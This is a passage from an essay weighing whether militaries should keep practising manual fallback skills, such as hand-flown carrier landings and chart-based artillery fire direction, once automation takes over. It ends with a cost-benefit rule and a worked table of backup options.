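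Executives at Sierra Nevada Corporation told TWZ that early landing practice builds muscle memory that will save lives when things go wrong. The company has a financial interest in this claim because it hopes to sell the Navy a trainer that can be used for such practice, and landing records offer the claim little support. T-45 students improved greatly during airfield practice, but their scores barely predicted their first carrier landings in the F/A-18 (a correlation of 0.11). Landing skill also starts to fade within weeks, so a habit formed in a trainer a year or more earlier may offer limited protection.

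The more important question is whether manual control still works when the software is unavailable. In a strong argument for giving up the manual skill, the U.S. Naval Institute article claims that enough electrical faults to disable the software would also make a manual landing impossible. If that is right, manual practice prepares pilots for a situation that almost never arises. The A-10 is different because its control cables work without the hydraulics.

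But a pilot can lose the software's help without any electrical fault. When an F-35C crashed on landing in 2022, the pilot had not switched on the jet's version of the system, according to Sandboxx. This could mean that pilots still need the manual skill, or that the jet should make it harder to land without the software. Changing the jet is probably cheaper, and it would help pilots every day.

The landing figures also support relying on the software. Even if pilots who had never learned to land by hand failed every time the software was off, their overall success rate would fall below the old 92% only if it was off on more than 6% of attempts. This comparison slightly overstates the software's advantage, because a pilot who misses the wire can usually try again, while one who cannot land at all may have to divert or eject. Still, the Navy seems to have good reason to give up most of the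 skill on jets with the upgrade.

### Artillery by hand

The US Army took the opposite approach with artillery. To aim a gun by hand at a target out of sight, soldiers in a fire direction centre plot the gun and the target on a chart with pins and measure the direction and distance between them. They then use printed tables to find how high to point the barrel, allowing for the wind and the difference in height. Corrections are measured in mils. A mil is 1/6,400 of a circle, which spans about 1 metre at a distance of 1 kilometre. If the shells land 100 metres to the left of a target 5 kilometres away, the crew turns the gun right by 100/5 = 20 mils.

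A computer system called AFATDS now does this much faster. *Field artillery back to emphasizing 'charts and darts'* (Sheftick, 2019) reports that the Army's artillery school began to teach less of the manual method around 2009. Electronic warfare in Crimea and elsewhere in Ukraine then shut such systems down, and by 2019 the school had put manual work back into all its courses. New fire-control soldiers started with charts and moved to the computer only once they understood the basics. They also had to switch between the two during field exercises.

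As of 2026, manual gunnery is still the foundation of the school's basic course for artillery officers, according to *How FA BOLC is Transforming in Contact* by Randolph, who manages the course. In a revised examination, each lieutenant must do all the main jobs of a fire direction centre alone, on both manual and automated missions. The school also tried AI tools as study aids but found them inconsistent on Army doctrine.

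This skill is more worth keeping than manual carrier landing because charts and tables work without power or a network, and soldiers can do much of the practice in a classroom, where mistakes are harmless. Soldiers who know the method may also notice when the computer gives an absurd answer because someone typed in the wrong position. An assistant commandant told Sheftick that manual training had made soldiers more proficient overall, though he gave no test results.

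The Army teaches some manual skills mainly to specialists. Sighting a howitzer by hand is mainly the job of the gunner, usually a sergeant, so the school emphasises it in a course for sergeants rather than in basic instruction. This approach saves a lot of training time, but a unit then needs enough specialists to cover every shift and replace casualties.

Jamming alone is a weaker reason to keep the charts than it may seem, because it can cut a computer off from the network or GPS but does not stop it doing arithmetic. A spare hand-held computer with no radio would solve much of that problem. The charts are better protection against a cyberattack or a dead battery. Using the charts also requires an accurate position for the gun, so an artillery unit that has always taken its position from GPS must know how to find it another way.

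### The case for letting a skill go

A force that keeps every manual skill in practice will be worse at something else. Sandboxx puts the cost of sending out a carrier for qualification at more than $1 million a day, and practice landings also wear out aircraft. Phillips-Levine responds to complaints about lost landing skill by arguing that pilots can spend the hours saved on other skills. An hour of combat practice may well save more lives than an hour of preparing for a software failure that few pilots will ever face.

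Training on new threats has to fit into the same hours as manual skills. Lieutenants on the artillery course get a single one-hour lesson on small drones. Randolph attributes the lack of hands-on training to a shortage of drones, so manual gunnery is not the direct cause. But any course that keeps all its old subjects will struggle to add new ones.

Practice can be dangerous too, as the Air Force found with manual reversion in the A-10 and the Airbus crew found at East Midlands. If a fallback is needed once in 100,000 flights, practising it on one flight in 50 could easily cause more accidents than it prevents.

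Practicing a skill too rarely to retain it may be worse than either maintaining it or giving it up. A yearly refresher in a skill that fades within two months takes up time and leaves crews unprepared for most of the year. It can also lead commanders to count on a fallback that will not work. If a service drops the skill openly, it can write orders that do not depend on it, such as diverting to an airfield or withdrawing the guns when the aid fails.

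The main argument against dropping a skill completely is that reversing the decision takes years. The artillery school could bring back its charts partly because some of its instructors had started their careers before digital systems. After another twenty years, there might have been none left. The Navy's return to celestial navigation was harder because it had stopped teaching the skill for several years. Keeping a few instructors and the written course costs little and makes it possible to teach everyone again.

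### A rule for deciding

Practising a skill is worthwhile if

p × C × (F₀ − F₁) > K

Here p is the yearly chance that a crew loses the aid when it badly needs it, and C is the cost of failing then. F₀ is the chance that an unpractised crew fails without the aid, and F₁ is the same chance for a practised crew. K is the yearly cost of practice, including the value of what else the crew could have learned in that time.

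In an example with invented figures, an artillery battery's failure to fire when infantry need support costs $4 million. When its computer is down, the battery fails 70% of the time without practice and 20% of the time if everyone practices, which costs $60,000 a year. If p is the chance in a given year that the computer is down when infantry need support, practice costs less than accepting the loss of skill when p × 4,000,000 × 0.50 is more than 60,000, or when p is above 3%.

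For the other options, the table likewise shows the yearly cost plus the expected loss from failures (p × C × the chance of failing). It lists the second computer twice, once sharing few weaknesses with the first and once sharing many.

| Option | Chance of failing once the aid is lost | Yearly cost | Total if p = 0.5% | Total if p = 5% | Total if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the loss | 70% | $0 | $14,000 | $140,000 | $560,000 |
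| Everyone practises | 20% | $60,000 | $64,000 | $100,000 | $220,000 |
| A few specialists | 35% | $20,000 | $27,000 | $90,000 | $300,000 |
| Second computer, few shared weaknesses | 10% | $40,000 | $42,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Second computer, many shared weaknesses | 30% | $40,000 | $46,000 | $100,000 | $280,000 |

A battery that will almost never lose its computer should accept the loss. If the chance of losing it is 5% or 20%, a truly separate second computer is the best single choice. If the only available backup shares many of the first computer's weaknesses, relying on specialists is cheapest at 5% and having everyone practice is cheapest at 20%.

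The battery can also combine practice for everyone with the more vulnerable backup. At 20%, this would cut the chance of failing from 30% to about 9%, because a practised crew can take over when both computers are down. The total would be about $169,000, less than for either measure alone.

Estimates of F₀ and F₁ should come from tests, and C depends on how a service weighs lives against money. The hardest number to estimate is p. Peacetime records will make it look small because nobody is attacking the aid. But a service cannot rebuild a skill on the day a war starts, so it should set p to the chance of losing the aid in the war it is preparing for, weighted by how likely that war is.
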